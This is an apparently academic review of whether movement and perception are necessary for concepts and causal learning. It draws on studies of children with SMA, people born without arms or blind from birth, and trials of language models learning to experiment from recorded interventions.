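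The other explanation is that these children get other people to move things for them. A child who cannot fetch her own cup has more need to say where it is than a toddler who can. She has to tell her father that it is behind the teapot, and she finds out at once if he has misunderstood. This explains her skill with spatial words better than close attention does. It is less obvious why asking for things would help her follow a hidden object, although learning words for places may make places easier to remember.

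Evidence from children without SMA gives some support to both explanations. Infants who keep their eyes on the hiding place are more likely to find the toy, so crawling may help mainly by teaching infants where to look. According to *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting*, infants' motor development also changes the information that adults give them, and infants who walk are more likely than crawlers to carry objects to their mothers to share.

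In a 1990 experiment by Foreman and colleagues, children aged four to six learned where objects were in a large room. Some walked by themselves, some walked while an experimenter led them, some rode in a wheelchair while the experimenter chose the route, and some rode in the wheelchair but told the experimenter where to go. The children who chose their own route did best, whether they walked or rode. A child who cannot move her legs can still choose her route if she can talk and somebody will push her where she asks.

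Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière warn against drawing conclusions about typical children from children with SMA, whose brains develop differently and who may use different mental processes to solve the same problems. This is a good reason not to infer that crawling does not help other children. But it does not support the claim that a child has to crawl to understand space, because a child who learns by an unusual route has still learned without crawling.

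### Finding the way through larger places

Rivière's toddlers searched for small objects and described where things were, but these tasks don't test whether someone can find a route through a village. Simms found that nine young adults with spina bifida took longer than nine able-bodied people to learn routes they were driven along, noticed fewer landmarks and drew poorer maps. In the first group, those who could walk did better than those who used wheelchairs. But spina bifida often affects the brain as well as the legs, and more severe cases may affect both more.

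Farran, Critten and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial Cognition in Children With Physical Disability*, tested 34 wheelchair users and 19 children who could walk, all with physical disabilities and special educational needs. The children planned a robot's route on a tablet, learned a route through a virtual maze and did a mental rotation task. They mostly scored about as expected for their non-verbal ability, but the wheelchair users did worse than expected on mental rotation. Nearly all the wheelchair users had cerebral palsy, compared with a third of the children who could walk, so brain injury could also explain this result.

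Farran and colleagues conclude that physical disability has minimal effect on spatial ability beyond that of the children's learning difficulties. But their comparison may underestimate the effect, because they measured non-verbal ability with pattern puzzles, which are partly spatial. If a lack of movement had lowered the children's scores on both the puzzles and the spatial tasks, adjusting for the puzzle scores would have hidden some of the effect.

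### Giving infants a way to move

Random assignment can show whether moving causes a psychological change. Uchiyama and colleagues let some infants who could not yet crawl drive a small powered vehicle by pulling a joystick, while others did not move. They then sat the infants in a room with sliding walls. When the side walls moved, infants who had driven swayed more, as if they themselves were moving. In a similar trial, Dahl and colleagues held infants over a visual cliff. The heart rates of those who had driven differed more between the deep and shallow sides, a sign of wariness.

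These trials are better evidence of causation than any comparison of crawlers with non-crawlers. But being wary of a drop is not the same as having a concept of space, and infants can see depth before they crawl. Unlike Held and Hein's carried kittens, Uchiyama's comparison infants were not passengers, so his trial cannot separate the effect of controlling the movement from the effect of being moved. Infants could also become wary without driving. Among Dahl's comparison infants, who could not get around by themselves, those who responded more to the moving walls also showed more signs of wariness.

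Powered mobility can also help children with SMA. Gnazzo and colleagues summarise a study of 32 children with type 1, averaging just over two years old, who received early training in powered mobility. The children became more independent in moving around and in daily activities, and their parents felt less stress. Their social and cognitive functioning improved gradually, with meaningful change only after 8 to 16 weeks. Gnazzo and colleagues mention no comparison group, and two-year-olds develop a good deal in four months anyway. In *Stimulating the motor development of very premature infants*, eight weeks of crawling practice on a mini-skateboard improved the infants' general development scores, particularly for communication. Neither result is about spatial concepts. A more useful trial would give some toddlers with SMA type 2 a chair they could drive and others the same number of rides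 as passengers, then test how well both groups could find their way around.

### Why crawling can matter without being necessary

Most newcomers to a town learn its layout by walking around. Those who have walked more usually know it better, and the walking is a cause of their knowledge. But someone who has only ever ridden in a car can learn the layout too, if she watches the turns or tells the driver where to go. The correlation between walking and knowledge among the other newcomers is not evidence that she can't learn the layout without walking.

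Crawling may likewise be a usual cause of spatial understanding. Healthy infants normally start seeing things from new places and choosing where to go by crawling, so those who crawl sooner have these experiences sooner. An eight-month-old who has not started to crawl has had little time or reason to find a substitute. A child with SMA has had more than two years to find one by the time she takes Rivière's tests, and has probably spent much of that time watching people and asking them for things.

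Nobody in these experiments tested children with SMA at nine months, when healthy crawlers have their clearest advantage, so a temporary delay in learning spatial concepts remains possible. The French results do count against the claim that children cannot acquire ordinary spatial concepts without moving themselves around. They fit the view that locomotion is a replaceable aid, although Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière proposed attention and other people's help as substitutes to explain results they already had. A stronger test would be to measure attention and help from others in infancy and see whether they predict which children with SMA later do well.

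## Concepts of actions never performed and sights never seen

The French toddlers with SMA had never walked behind anything, but they had watched other people do it, and they knew what "behind" meant. The constitutive claim, that action is part of thinking, implies that they should still have lacked part of the word's meaning. It also implies that a person born without arms lacks part of the meaning of "throw", however well she reasons in general. If perception is part of thinking too, a person born blind lacks part of the meaning of "sparkle". Psychologists have looked for these gaps mostly in adults, who can answer questions themselves and sit through long, difficult tests.

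### What a concept might be made of

In Lawrence Barsalou's theory of perceptual symbols, concepts are made of experience. Someone who meets a few dogs stores parts of what she saw, heard and felt, and later recombines them to simulate a dog. She can also combine parts of different experiences to think about a dragon. If she has never had one kind of experience, she has to build her concepts from other kinds.

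Theories of motor simulation give movement a larger role. Friedemann Pulvermüller argues that brain cells that are active together become connected, so a child who hears "kick" while kicking links the word to the movement. Hearing the word later activates the cells that control the leg, and this activity is part of understanding it. Giacomo Rizzolatti and colleagues discovered mirror neurons in macaques, which fire both when a monkey does something and when it sees the same thing done. They similarly proposed that people understand an action immediately because seeing it activates the commands they would use to perform it themselves. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023), in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, point out that someone born without arms has no commands for arm movements to activate. The part of the brain that would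 have controlled the arms seems to control neighbouring parts of the body instead.

Other theories hold that concepts are amodal, meaning that they are not in the format of any one sense or of movement. Jerry Fodor thought that the mind converts information from the senses into symbols and thinks using only those symbols. Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza take a middle position called grounding by interaction. They think that concepts are amodal but connected to the systems for sensing and moving, which enrich them. A concept without these connections would still work but be "isolated" or "impoverished".

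| Theory | "Throw", for someone born without arms | "Red", for someone born blind |
|---|---|---|
| **Motor simulation** | Slow or shallow understanding | No clear prediction |
| **Perceptual symbols** | Nearly normal, built from watching others | Seriously incomplete |
| **Grounding by interaction** | Usable but less rich | Usable but less rich |
| **Fully amodal** | Normal, given enough information | Normal, given enough information |

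The predictions overlap a good deal. Only motor simulation clearly predicts trouble with "throw", and a small deficit with "red" would be consistent with almost any of the theories. Ostarek and Bottini therefore ask the simpler question of whether simulation is necessary for using a concept, helpful but not necessary, or of no use.

### Why brain scans and reaction times do not settle it

Brain scans show that action words and the sight of actions often activate areas involved in movement. This fits motor simulation, but it also fits the amodal theories, because the activity may come after the person has understood the word or action. For example, when people born without arms watch someone use a hand, the areas that control their own mouths and feet become active. They can't be copying the hand movement. More likely, they recognise the action first, and their brains then prepare to do it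 with the mouth or feet.

Evidence from reaction times has a similar problem. People who have just read that a ranger saw an eagle in the sky are quicker to recognise a picture of an eagle with its wings spread than one with its wings folded. They may have pictured the bird, or they may have stored in some amodal form the fact that its wings were spread, which would speed them up just as much. When researchers showed people visual noise meant to disrupt mental imagery, the advantage did not reliably shrink.

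The best-known reaction-time result for movement is the action-sentence compatibility effect, which Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported in 2002. People judged whether sentences made sense, and answered "yes" by moving a hand towards or away from the body. They answered faster when the movement matched the sentence, such as a movement towards themselves after "Art handed you the pen". In the first experiment, with 35 participants, the effect was 155 milliseconds on an average response of about 1.8 seconds, which is large for this kind of research. Psychologists often cited the effect as evidence that understanding a sentence involves rehearsing the action it describes.

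The effect has not replicated. In Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, 18 laboratories ran a later version of the experiment and analysed data from 1,278 people. Both Glenberg and Kaschak took part. The team had stated in advance that an effect under 50 milliseconds would be too small to be of interest. Among native English speakers, the effect was within about 12 milliseconds of zero, and no single laboratory found a significant effect.

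*Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels*, a consensus paper by researchers in the field, offers a partial defence. In almost every laboratory, participants' scores had two peaks, one above zero and one below, which could mean that the sentence helped some people and hindered others. The paper also blames the complicated procedure, in which people had to decide on each trial whether to respond and in which direction. But the two peaks may instead come from differences between sentences. Each participant heard a given sentence in only one of its four combinations with a response, so these differences could raise some people's scores and lower others'. Morey and colleagues suspect that such differences make the effect unreliable. If a theory counts both help and hindrance as support, its proponents also need to predict who will be helped and who will be hindered.

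Even a reliable effect would have been hard to interpret. *Sentence-based mental simulations* notes that the critical sentences tend to end with words such as "to you", which might prompt a movement towards the body without any simulation of the whole sentence. The failed replication removes one of the theory's main supports, but it doesn't show that motor simulation never happens. As Morey and colleagues say, other behavioural methods and brain imaging need their own checks.

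Better evidence comes from interfering with simulation to see whether understanding suffers. In a 2020 experiment, 205 people decided whether words named living things while doing a visual task with meaningless shapes. The more visual experience people associate with the thing named, the more the visual task interfered. So visual simulation probably helps sighted people use concepts. Results for movement are much less consistent. Magnetic stimulation of the brain's motor areas has sped up responses to action verbs in some experiments, slowed them in others, and made no difference in others. The stimulation can also spread to connected areas, so even a consistent result would not prove that the motor areas were responsible.

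None of these experiments can show that simulation is necessary, because the participants had all acted and seen for decades. Testing whether it is necessary requires people who never had the experience.

### Arm actions seen by people without arms

Vannuscorps and Caramazza tested eight adults born without normal arms and compared them with 27 people of about the same age. An actress mimed twenty actions, such as playing the guitar or cutting with scissors. Participants first saw a third of a second of each mime, then clips that got slightly longer each time, until they could name the action. Those born without normal arms needed a median of 4.3 steps, and the comparison group needed 4.7. Both groups could therefore recognise a typical mime from less than a second of film.

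Only three of the eight people described as "without arms" had no arms at all. One had normal, working hands attached just below the shoulders, and others had a few fingers or part of an upper arm. Someone with hands at her shoulders may well be able to simulate using scissors. But one of the three with no arms was also among the five people Vannuscorps and Caramazza had tested in an earlier study, all of whom did as well as the comparison group. That person is unlikely to have relied on the commands for moving fingers.

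In the second experiment, participants saw only twelve moving dots, which marked an actor's head and main joints, and had to name the action. In the earlier study, three of the five people had more trouble with arm actions than with leg actions, relative to the comparison group, but the other two did slightly better with arm actions. Vannuscorps and Caramazza took those two as proof that vision alone is enough to recognise actions even in such sparse images. They later noticed that about 30% of ordinary people have a bigger advantage for arm actions than these two did, so the two might still have recognised arm actions less well than they would have if they had arms. They therefore tested three more people.

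With the larger sample, the conclusion changed. The seven people who had legs recognised a median of 10 out of 20 arm actions and 18 out of 20 leg actions, compared with 14 and 17 in the comparison group. The eighth person, who had no legs either, did worse than the comparison group on both. When participants saw the same arm actions mimed in ordinary video, almost everyone recognised almost all of them, so the actions themselves weren't unfamiliar. (Scores this close to perfect could hide a small difference, but not one as large as the difference with dots.)

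Vannuscorps and Caramazza now think motor simulation works as a back-up. People normally recognise an action by matching what they see to a stored description of how bodies move, which requires no experience of performing the action. When the match fails, they can mentally copy the movement, which keeps it in mind for longer and may remind them of something they do themselves. Vannuscorps and Caramazza compare simulation to lip-reading, which helps people follow speech in a noisy room, though they can follow speech on the telephone without it.

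This account explains the results neatly, but it was devised after the results were known. It has some independent support from the finding that people born without arms are worse than others at remembering hand postures for even a few seconds, a task that copying should help with. But people born without arms have also never seen their own arms move, and their poorer memory could be due to that rather than to an inability to copy.

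The result also partly supports the idea that action is a replaceable aid. The participants' average age was 48, so they had spent decades watching other people's arms. Watching seems to have completely replaced acting for ordinary scenes, but it did not for moving dots. That deficit is lasting but very narrow, and nobody has checked whether practice with dots would remove it.

Having a concept of an action also takes more than recognising it. A person who can name throwing might still have a poor idea of what a thrower is trying to do or where the ball will go. In earlier studies, however, people born without hands looked ahead to where a hand was going, as other people do, and were as good at using fine details of a movement to guess its outcome or what the actor had in mind. None of these studies tested whether they know how a heavy ball feels in the hand, which is the knowledge they are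 most likely to lack.

### Telling left hands from right

When you judge whether a picture of a twisted hand shows a left or a right, you may feel yourself trying to turn your own hand to match. People take longer when the position would be awkward to adopt, and psychologists long regarded this delay as a sign of motor simulation. *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task* describes a man born without arms, and with no sensation of phantom arms, who was as fast and accurate as other people and also took longer over awkward positions. He must have got his sense of what is awkward from somewhere else, perhaps from watching people, so the delay does not prove motor simulation in anyone.

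*Motor control drives visual bodily judgements* (Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues, 2020) used more complicated hand positions and a larger sample: 17 people born with one hand, 16 who had lost a hand, and 21 with two hands. Those born with one hand made more mistakes about the hand they had than about the one they lacked. They could tell left from right hands as well as the other groups, but when unsure they tended to guess that the picture showed the missing hand. Maimon-Mor and colleagues suggest that people with two hands mentally try out both at once, while people born with one hand try only that hand and answer that the picture shows the other if they run out of time. A computer simulation based on this idea reproduced the pattern, but the researchers had manually adjusted its settings to fit the data, so this shows only that the explanation could work.

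The amputees provided the strongest evidence for simulation. Many amputees feel that they can still move the missing hand, and those who could tap its fingers faster were also faster at judging the pictures, with a correlation of 0.70. Age at amputation made no clear difference. The correlation is imprecise because it comes from only 15 people, but vision can't easily explain it, since nobody can see a phantom hand.

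On difficult positions, people born with one hand were slower than amputees but not significantly slower than people with two hands. The study's title is therefore a little too strong. People seem to use motor simulation for this task when they have it, and those who lack it do the task somewhat differently and almost as well.

### Expressions on other people's faces

Moebius syndrome, which paralyses the face from birth, allows a similar test of the theory that people recognise expressions by mimicking them. Supporters think covert mimicry matters especially when an expression is brief or subtle, so people with the syndrome should never be as good as others at recognising such expressions.

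For Vannuscorps, Andres and Caramazza (2020), *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation*, 11 people with the syndrome took five tests, chosen because they were hard or because supporters of simulation had said it should matter for them. The tests involved:

- naming an expression shown for 150 milliseconds
- naming one shown for a second
- naming expressions of varying intensity in video clips
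- judging a person's state of mind from the eyes alone
- telling real smiles from forced ones

The comparison group was 25 highly educated young adults. To count as normal, a participant had to score no more than 0.85 standard deviations below that group's average on every test.

Two of the 11 managed it. Relative to the comparison group, they did at least as well at recognising expressions as at recognising faces or hearing emotion in a voice, and they confused the same expressions with each other as other people do. Both could move their faces very slightly, but they made much the same small movements whichever expression they tried to copy, and viewers could not tell which one they were attempting. One of them was among the most severely paralysed of the 11. Either case alone would be enough to refute the claim of necessity.

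The other nine fell short on at least one test, but passing all five was a strict criterion. About four in five people like those in the comparison group would pass any given test. If the results were unrelated to each other, only about a third would pass all five. They probably are related, so the true share should be higher, but many people with mobile faces would fail too.

Seven of the nine were at least as weak at recognising faces or hearing emotion in voices, neither of which should depend on copying an expression. Moebius syndrome often affects eyesight and eye movements, and the participants who did worse on expressions also tended to do worse on a general test of visual perception. Visual problems therefore probably explain much of their difficulty with expressions, but the study can't show that they explain all of it. The only participant with complete facial paralysis was significantly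 worse at telling real smiles from forced ones than at any of the three comparison tasks. A supporter of simulation would predict this, but it is one result among dozens of comparisons and could easily be chance. It would be worth testing more people with complete facial paralysis and good eyesight on that task.

### What blind people know about light

Blindness is a harder test than missing arms or a paralysed face, because no other sense can provide the experience of light or colour. John Locke thought that no explanation could give someone born blind the idea of colour. In the 1930s, some psychologists called blind people's use of visual words "verbalisms", meaning that the words were empty.

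Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman showed in 1985 that even small blind children can understand what looking is. Kelly, a blind four-year-old, held out her hands when asked to look, but when asked to stop her mother from seeing an object, she put it in her pocket. She knew that looking worked differently for her and for her mother.

*There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye* (Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues, 2019) compared how 25 adults blind from birth and 22 sighted adults rated how similar pairs of verbs were in meaning. Each person rated about two thousand pairs over six to eight hours. For verbs of light such as "sparkle" and "glimmer", the blind group's average ratings correlated at 0.93 with those of a separate sighted group, and the sighted participants' ratings correlated with them at 0.91. The blind participants knew that a blaze is brighter than a glow and that a twinkle is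 less steady. They also distinguished a quick peek from a long stare, and they agreed with each other about visual verbs as much as the sighted participants did.

Bedny and colleagues think it unlikely that blind people produce such ratings just by remembering which words tend to occur together, because similarity ratings usually predict how people do on other tests of meaning, and because blind people also use these words sensibly in conversation and define them well. One blind woman explained that you could sit on a rocking chair and not notice its colour. The argument is convincing for words like "notice", but it is less clear how much a blind person knows about glimmering beyond which words are similar in meaning.

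Ostarek and Bottini raise a different objection, that a blind person could understand "glimmer" by simulating something like a faint, unsteady sound. The ratings of light verbs depended mainly on brightness and steadiness, and sounds also vary in strength and steadiness. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* uses the term "remappable" for concepts that people usually acquire through vision but can also acquire through another sense, such as the shape of a cup, which they can learn by touch. If "glimmer" is remappable, blind people's success with it is not evidence against Barsalou's theory.

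### Animals and colours

Colour is much harder to remap, and blind people's knowledge of it is less like sighted people's. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019), 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people sorted cards with the names of 30 animals by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour. Sighted people put the pig with the flamingo because both are pink, and the polar bear with the swan and the sheep. Blind people's answers showed no such groups.

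Blind people seem to work out what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is, rather than learning it from descriptions. They know that a bat is a mammal and flies, and conclude that it has fur like a mammal and a body shaped like a bird's. This works well for shape and texture but badly for colour, because related animals often have different colours. Blind people's colour groups did follow biological relationships to some extent, while those of sighted people did not. If blind people had learned from descriptions, colour should have been the easiest of the three, because sighted people agree far more on the words for an animal's colour than on words for its shape.

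Inference also misses details. Only sighted people put the hippo, rhino, elephant and pig in a separate group when sorting animals by texture. Blind people's rankings of animals by size agreed less with those of sighted people, and according to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. A more recent study, *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, asked people to list the features of things and to act them out in silence. Blind and sighted people shared much of their knowledge, and the differences in detail were largest for animals. The two groups gestured equally often for objects that people handle.

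Some of these gaps may come from lack of interest rather than lack of sight. It makes little difference to a blind person whether a hippo is grey, but it is useful to know that a green banana isn't ripe. Most blind people in an earlier study could name the colours of fruit and vegetables, although they did not use colour to sort them.

Blind people also understand how colour works, even when they don't know a particular thing's colour. The National Eye Institute (2021), describing a later study from the same laboratory, reports that they expect two bananas to be the same colour and can explain why. They also know that two cars may well differ. They may not know what colour marigolds are, but they know that marigolds have a typical colour and that one would have to see them to find out. This seems close to the reverse of Locke's example, in which a blind person had memorised that marigolds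 are yellow but had no idea what sort of property yellow was.

### Helen Keller

Helen Keller, Turing's example of a pupil without sight or hearing, could see and hear until an illness at 19 months. By then she had been walking for about seven months and had begun to talk. In her autobiography she recalled that she kept making a sound for "water" after she had lost all her other words.

Keller could still feel and move, and before she had any formal language she invented signs, such as a pull for "come" and a push for "go". When she wanted bread, she mimed cutting and buttering it. Anne Sullivan, who became her teacher when Keller was six, spelled words into her palm while Keller handled the things they named. Keller later earned a degree from Radcliffe College and wrote several books.

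She had almost finished what Piaget called the sensorimotor stage when she fell ill, and she could still explore by touch afterwards. Her case is therefore not evidence against the view that thought develops from action. If anything, it fits that view, since she learned language largely through her hands. It shows that a person can acquire a rich language and an education through touch, with a little help from taste and smell, after a short period of sight and hearing. We can't tell from one case how much that period contributed.

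Keller also wrote that she could understand how scarlet differs from crimson because she knew that an orange does not smell like a grapefruit. This is pure remapping, and it resembles Locke's story of a blind man who decided that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. One learns little about scarlet from either comparison, but Keller's at least has the right structure, because two shades of red, like two citrus fruits, are different members of the same family.

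### Must there be simulation of some kind?

Ostarek and Bottini warn that people born without arms could still be simulating what they have seen. Most people may also think about actions this way. A meta-analysis of brain-imaging studies found that thinking about actions consistently activated areas in and around those that respond to visual motion, but not motor areas. If most people rely mainly on what actions look like, someone born without arms is missing less than theories of motor simulation imply. Only studying someone who has neither performed nor seen throwing, such as a person born blind and without arms, could show whether the concept requires at least one of these experiences.

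Ostarek and Bottini then use colour to argue for a stronger conclusion, that no simulation of any kind is strictly necessary. Some people blind from birth judge the similarity of colours so accurately that their ratings reproduce the colour wheel, with red next to orange and orange next to yellow. They can't be simulating colours they have never seen, and brain scans suggest that they aren't simulating smells or sounds instead. When sighted people compare colours, similar colours produce similar activity in a visual area, but in blind people this pattern appears in an area associated with language.

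The scans are the weakest step in the argument. Ostarek and Bottini acknowledge that scans can't show what a brain area contributes to a task and may miss differences between individuals. Different blind people may remap colour in different ways, one to smells and another to sounds. Averaging over the group would then hide the remapping and leave only what they have in common, which is language. A better test would ask each person what, if anything, colours are like for them, then check whether interfering with the sense they describe disrupts their judgements about colour.

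It is also unclear whether these people's success shows that they have the whole concept. A blind person who knows the colour wheel can draw correct conclusions about red, which is much of what a concept is for, but she can't pick out a red apple by sight. Amodal theorists will say that she has the concept and lacks only a way to apply it, while followers of Barsalou will say that part of the concept is missing. Since both sides agree about what she can do and differ over whether to call it having the full concept, more data on the colour wheel won't settle the dispute.

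The evidence that people can understand an action without having performed it is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that they can do so without any simulation. None of these cases refutes the perceptual claim, that a mind needs some sort of perception. People born blind learned about colour by listening to sighted people or reading Braille, and a lifetime of other experience helped them make sense of what they were told.

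## Scientific reasoning and the need to intervene

A blind person can learn that marigolds are yellow by asking someone who has seen one. But even people with perfect sight often can't tell by looking which of two things causes the other. This is the basis of the strongest argument that a reasoner has to act. Ma and Narayanan rely on this argument when they say that an agent can learn about cause and effect only by acting and receiving feedback.

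### Why watching may not be enough

Suppose a panel has two lights, X and Y, each with the value 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. Each light is on half the time, and the two agree 80% of the time. So both are on 40% of the time, both are off 40% of the time, and each is on alone 10% of the time. Someone who watches for long enough can learn these percentages as precisely as she likes.

Perhaps X causes Y, so that X comes on by itself half the time and Y matches it with probability 0.8. Or perhaps Y causes X in the same way. Both explanations produce exactly the same percentages, so she cannot tell which is true, however long she watches. It may also be that neither light affects the other and both depend on a hidden switch, each matching it about 89% of the time.

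Now suppose she sets X to 1 herself, whatever it would otherwise have been. If X causes Y, Y is on with probability 0.8, as before. If Y causes X, she has overridden Y's effect on X without changing Y, so Y is on with its usual probability of 0.5.

| | X causes Y | Y causes X | Hidden switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Y = 1 when she sees X = 1** | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Y = 1 when she sets X to 1** | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
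| **X = 1 when she sets Y to 1** | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

If she sets X to 1 twenty times, Y should come on about 16 times if X is the cause and about 10 times if it isn't. To tell the other two explanations apart, she would have to set Y as well. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosophers James Woodward and Clark Glymour developed the formal theory behind this kind of reasoning around 2000.

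Sometimes we can work out what causes what just by watching. If Y always comes on a second after X, Y probably isn't the cause, though a hidden switch could still control both. If there is a third light, Z, and X and Z are uncorrelated but each tends to be on when Y is, then Y can't be causing both, because that would make X and Z correlated. A blown fuse that puts out only X is as informative as switching X off on purpose. But with only two lights, no clues from timing and no accidents, somebody has to intervene.

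### Whose hand is on the switch

The conclusion that somebody has to intervene is weaker than the claim that the learner has to choose the interventions, or the claim that she has to make them with her own body.

The argument doesn't support the claim about her body. The probabilities in the table are the same whoever sets the lights. If a stranger sets X to 1 twenty times and Y comes on 16 times, anyone who watches him or reads his notes can draw the same conclusion he can. They do need to know that he set X from outside, and didn't just press the button whenever he saw Y light up. Making the choices herself has a practical advantage, because people usually know why they made their own choices, whereas a watcher has to find out. But good notes can supply the same information.

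The learner has to choose an intervention only when no record answers her question. If nobody has ever set X, she could read everything written about the panel and still not know whether X causes Y. But she can ask someone to set it. A person who says "turn X on", or who raises an eyebrow when an assistant points to X, chooses an intervention just as much as someone who presses the button. The only questions she couldn't have someone else test for her are about her own body, such as whether she can lift a kettle.

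So the argument shows that a person who could send no signals might be unable to answer some new questions, unless someone else happened to ask the same questions. It doesn't show that a person who can signal but not move is at a disadvantage. Someone who believes that action matters could still reply that, in practice, people learn much more from their own experiments than from watching other people's.

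### Choosing tests and watching them

Psychologists usually study this by pairing, or "yoking", each watcher with a person who chooses the tests, so that both see the same tests and results. The carried kittens in Held and Hein's experiment similarly saw what their partners saw.

Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave 306 adults a web page with a machine and four objects, some of which could switch the machine on. For half the participants, any one of the right objects was enough. For the other half, all the right objects had to be on the machine together, a kind of rule that adults tend to miss. A third chose their own tests, a third watched, and the rest proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's tests.

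In *Children's use of interventions to learn causal structure* (McCormack, Bramley and colleagues, 2016), children aged five to eight had to work out how three shapes on a box made one another spin. Either one shape turned the other two (a common cause), or the first turned the second and the second turned the third (a chain). Some children chose what to do, some did what the experimenter told them, and some watched.

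In *The importance of discovery in children's causal learning* (Sobel and Sommerville, 2010), 61 four-year-olds learned which lights on a box turned on which others. One group pressed the buttons and then watched the experimenter, another watched and then pressed, and a third only watched.

| Study | What the score measures | Chose tests | Acted on instruction | Only watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
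| **Samiei and colleagues, all objects needed** | People who identified exactly the right objects | 69% | – | 45% |
| **McCormack and colleagues, chain** | Children who chose the right structure | 56% | 49% | 46% |
| **McCormack and colleagues, common cause** | Children who chose the right structure | 76% | 80% | 66% |
| **Sobel and Sommerville, chain** | Questions answered correctly | 79% | – | 60% |
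| **Sobel and Sommerville, common cause** | Questions answered correctly | 85% | – | 69% |

People who chose did better than people who watched in every row, but the size of the advantage is very uncertain. With 51 people in each of Samiei's groups, the true difference could be anywhere from about 5 to 43 percentage points. None of McCormack's differences was statistically significant, although with 70 children per group the study could have missed a fairly large one. Sobel and Sommerville's groups weren't yoked. The children who only watched saw the experimenter press each button once, while those who went first pressed buttons at least 15 times before seeing the same demonstration, so they may have done better just because they had more evidence.

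The watchers also learned a good deal. In Samiei's experiment, they named exactly the right objects 45% of the time, compared with about 6% for random guessing. People who proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's tests managed only 12%. Samiei and colleagues conclude that choosing a test helps only if you see its result. That is probably true, but this group may have done badly only because results from a different test can be misleading.

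### Is it the choosing or the moving?

Testing an idea involves deciding what to do and then moving to do it, and paralysis hinders only the moving. Earlier work with adults, which Sobel and Sommerville build on, separated the two. Undergraduates pressed buttons to find out how four lights affected each other. Those who decided which buttons to press got every question about a set of lights right 49% of the time. Others followed a computer's instructions to press the same buttons in the same order, and got every question right only 20% of the time. Both groups made the same movements, so moving can't explain the difference.

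Lagnado and Sloman (2004), in *The Advantage of Timely Intervention*, also found that adults who intervened identified a causal chain more often than those who observed. They found no difference between people who chose their interventions and people who followed instructions, but the task was so hard that fewer than one in five in either of those groups got it right, which may have hidden a difference. They tested another explanation for the advantage of intervening, that people can use timing as a clue. Whatever changes just after you press a button is probably an effect of pressing it. An observer can use the same clue if she knows when someone else pressed the button.

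In McCormack's study, children who acted on instruction did about as well as those who chose their own tests. But the quality of the tests predicted success with the chain only in children who had chosen them. This suggests that a good test mainly helps a child who has in mind the question it answers. A child who watches sees answers to someone else's questions, perhaps in an order that makes no sense to her.

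If that is the problem, seeing the interventions in a better order should help. In a further experiment, undergraduates only watched, and all saw the same 40 interventions. When these came in a logical order, with the effects of each light first and the decisive tests afterwards, they got everything right 85% of the time, compared with 60% in a random order. Those who saw the logical order also did better than students in the earlier experiments who had chosen their own tests on the same arrangements of lights, partly because those students did not always think of the decisive tests.

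Small movements can be enough to learn about physical properties. In *Children's active physical learning is as effective and goal-targeted as adults'* (2022), 101 children and 24 adults tried to work out which objects on a screen were heavier, or which attracted or repelled each other. Those who moved the objects with a touchscreen did better than those who only watched. They could not have felt weight through the glass, so they must have judged it from how the objects moved.

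None of these experiments included people who choose each test, have someone else carry it out, and see the result, though this group matters most for paralysis. The closest evidence is Foreman's wheelchair experiment, in which choosing the route mattered but walking it did not. If choosing is also what helps here, people who direct an assistant should do as well as people who use their own hands.

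Any such experiment would need to be large. Studies of how people learn movements often use the same yoked design, and they seemed to show that people clearly benefit from controlling their own practice. But *Meta-Analytic Findings in the Self-Controlled Motor Learning Literature* concludes that these studies were too small, that the published results were biased, and that together they lacked evidential value. Many experiments on causal learning, a separate area of research, are also small.

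### Learning to experiment from other people's records

A related argument was once common in AI. Pearl held that a program which only finds patterns in recorded data can learn correlations but can't reason about experiments, however its designers train it. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind and Stanford tested whether a program could learn to experiment from records of other people's experiments.

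In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) built a simulated system of five variables, A to E, with different causal links in each round. An expert program set each variable in turn to see how the others changed, then used the results to push one variable as high as possible. A neural network learned to imitate recordings of the expert, without taking any actions of its own during training. In these recordings, D never influenced E, even indirectly.

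The researchers then let the network act in systems where D was the main influence on E. It experimented, found the new link and scored close to the best possible. Its choices matched the best strategy more often than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value so far. In a harder version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the network learned to experiment on exactly those five, even in combinations that were missing from the recordings.

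Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, did something similar with objects described in words. It had to identify whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward. It was first given four worked examples in which only two of these properties were ever rewarded. It could then identify the third as the rewarded property in a new test, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

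This doesn't contradict the argument about the two lights, because the recordings the network learned from were full of interventions. Lampinen and colleagues compare this to reading a scientific paper, which reports an experiment whether or not the reader carried it out. The network also had to intervene when it was tested, because it could not discover a new system's links by observation alone. So one can learn how to experiment from records, but finding out something no record contains still takes a new experiment. The systems were small and had no feedback loops, and Lampinen and colleagues expected training on a program's own actions to work better in most cases.

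Language models were poor experimenters at first. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes two earlier studies. In a 2022 study, GPT-3 and PaLM could not work out causes from observations of a machine like Samiei's. In a 2025 study, models reliably found the rule when any one object was enough, but failed when several were needed together.

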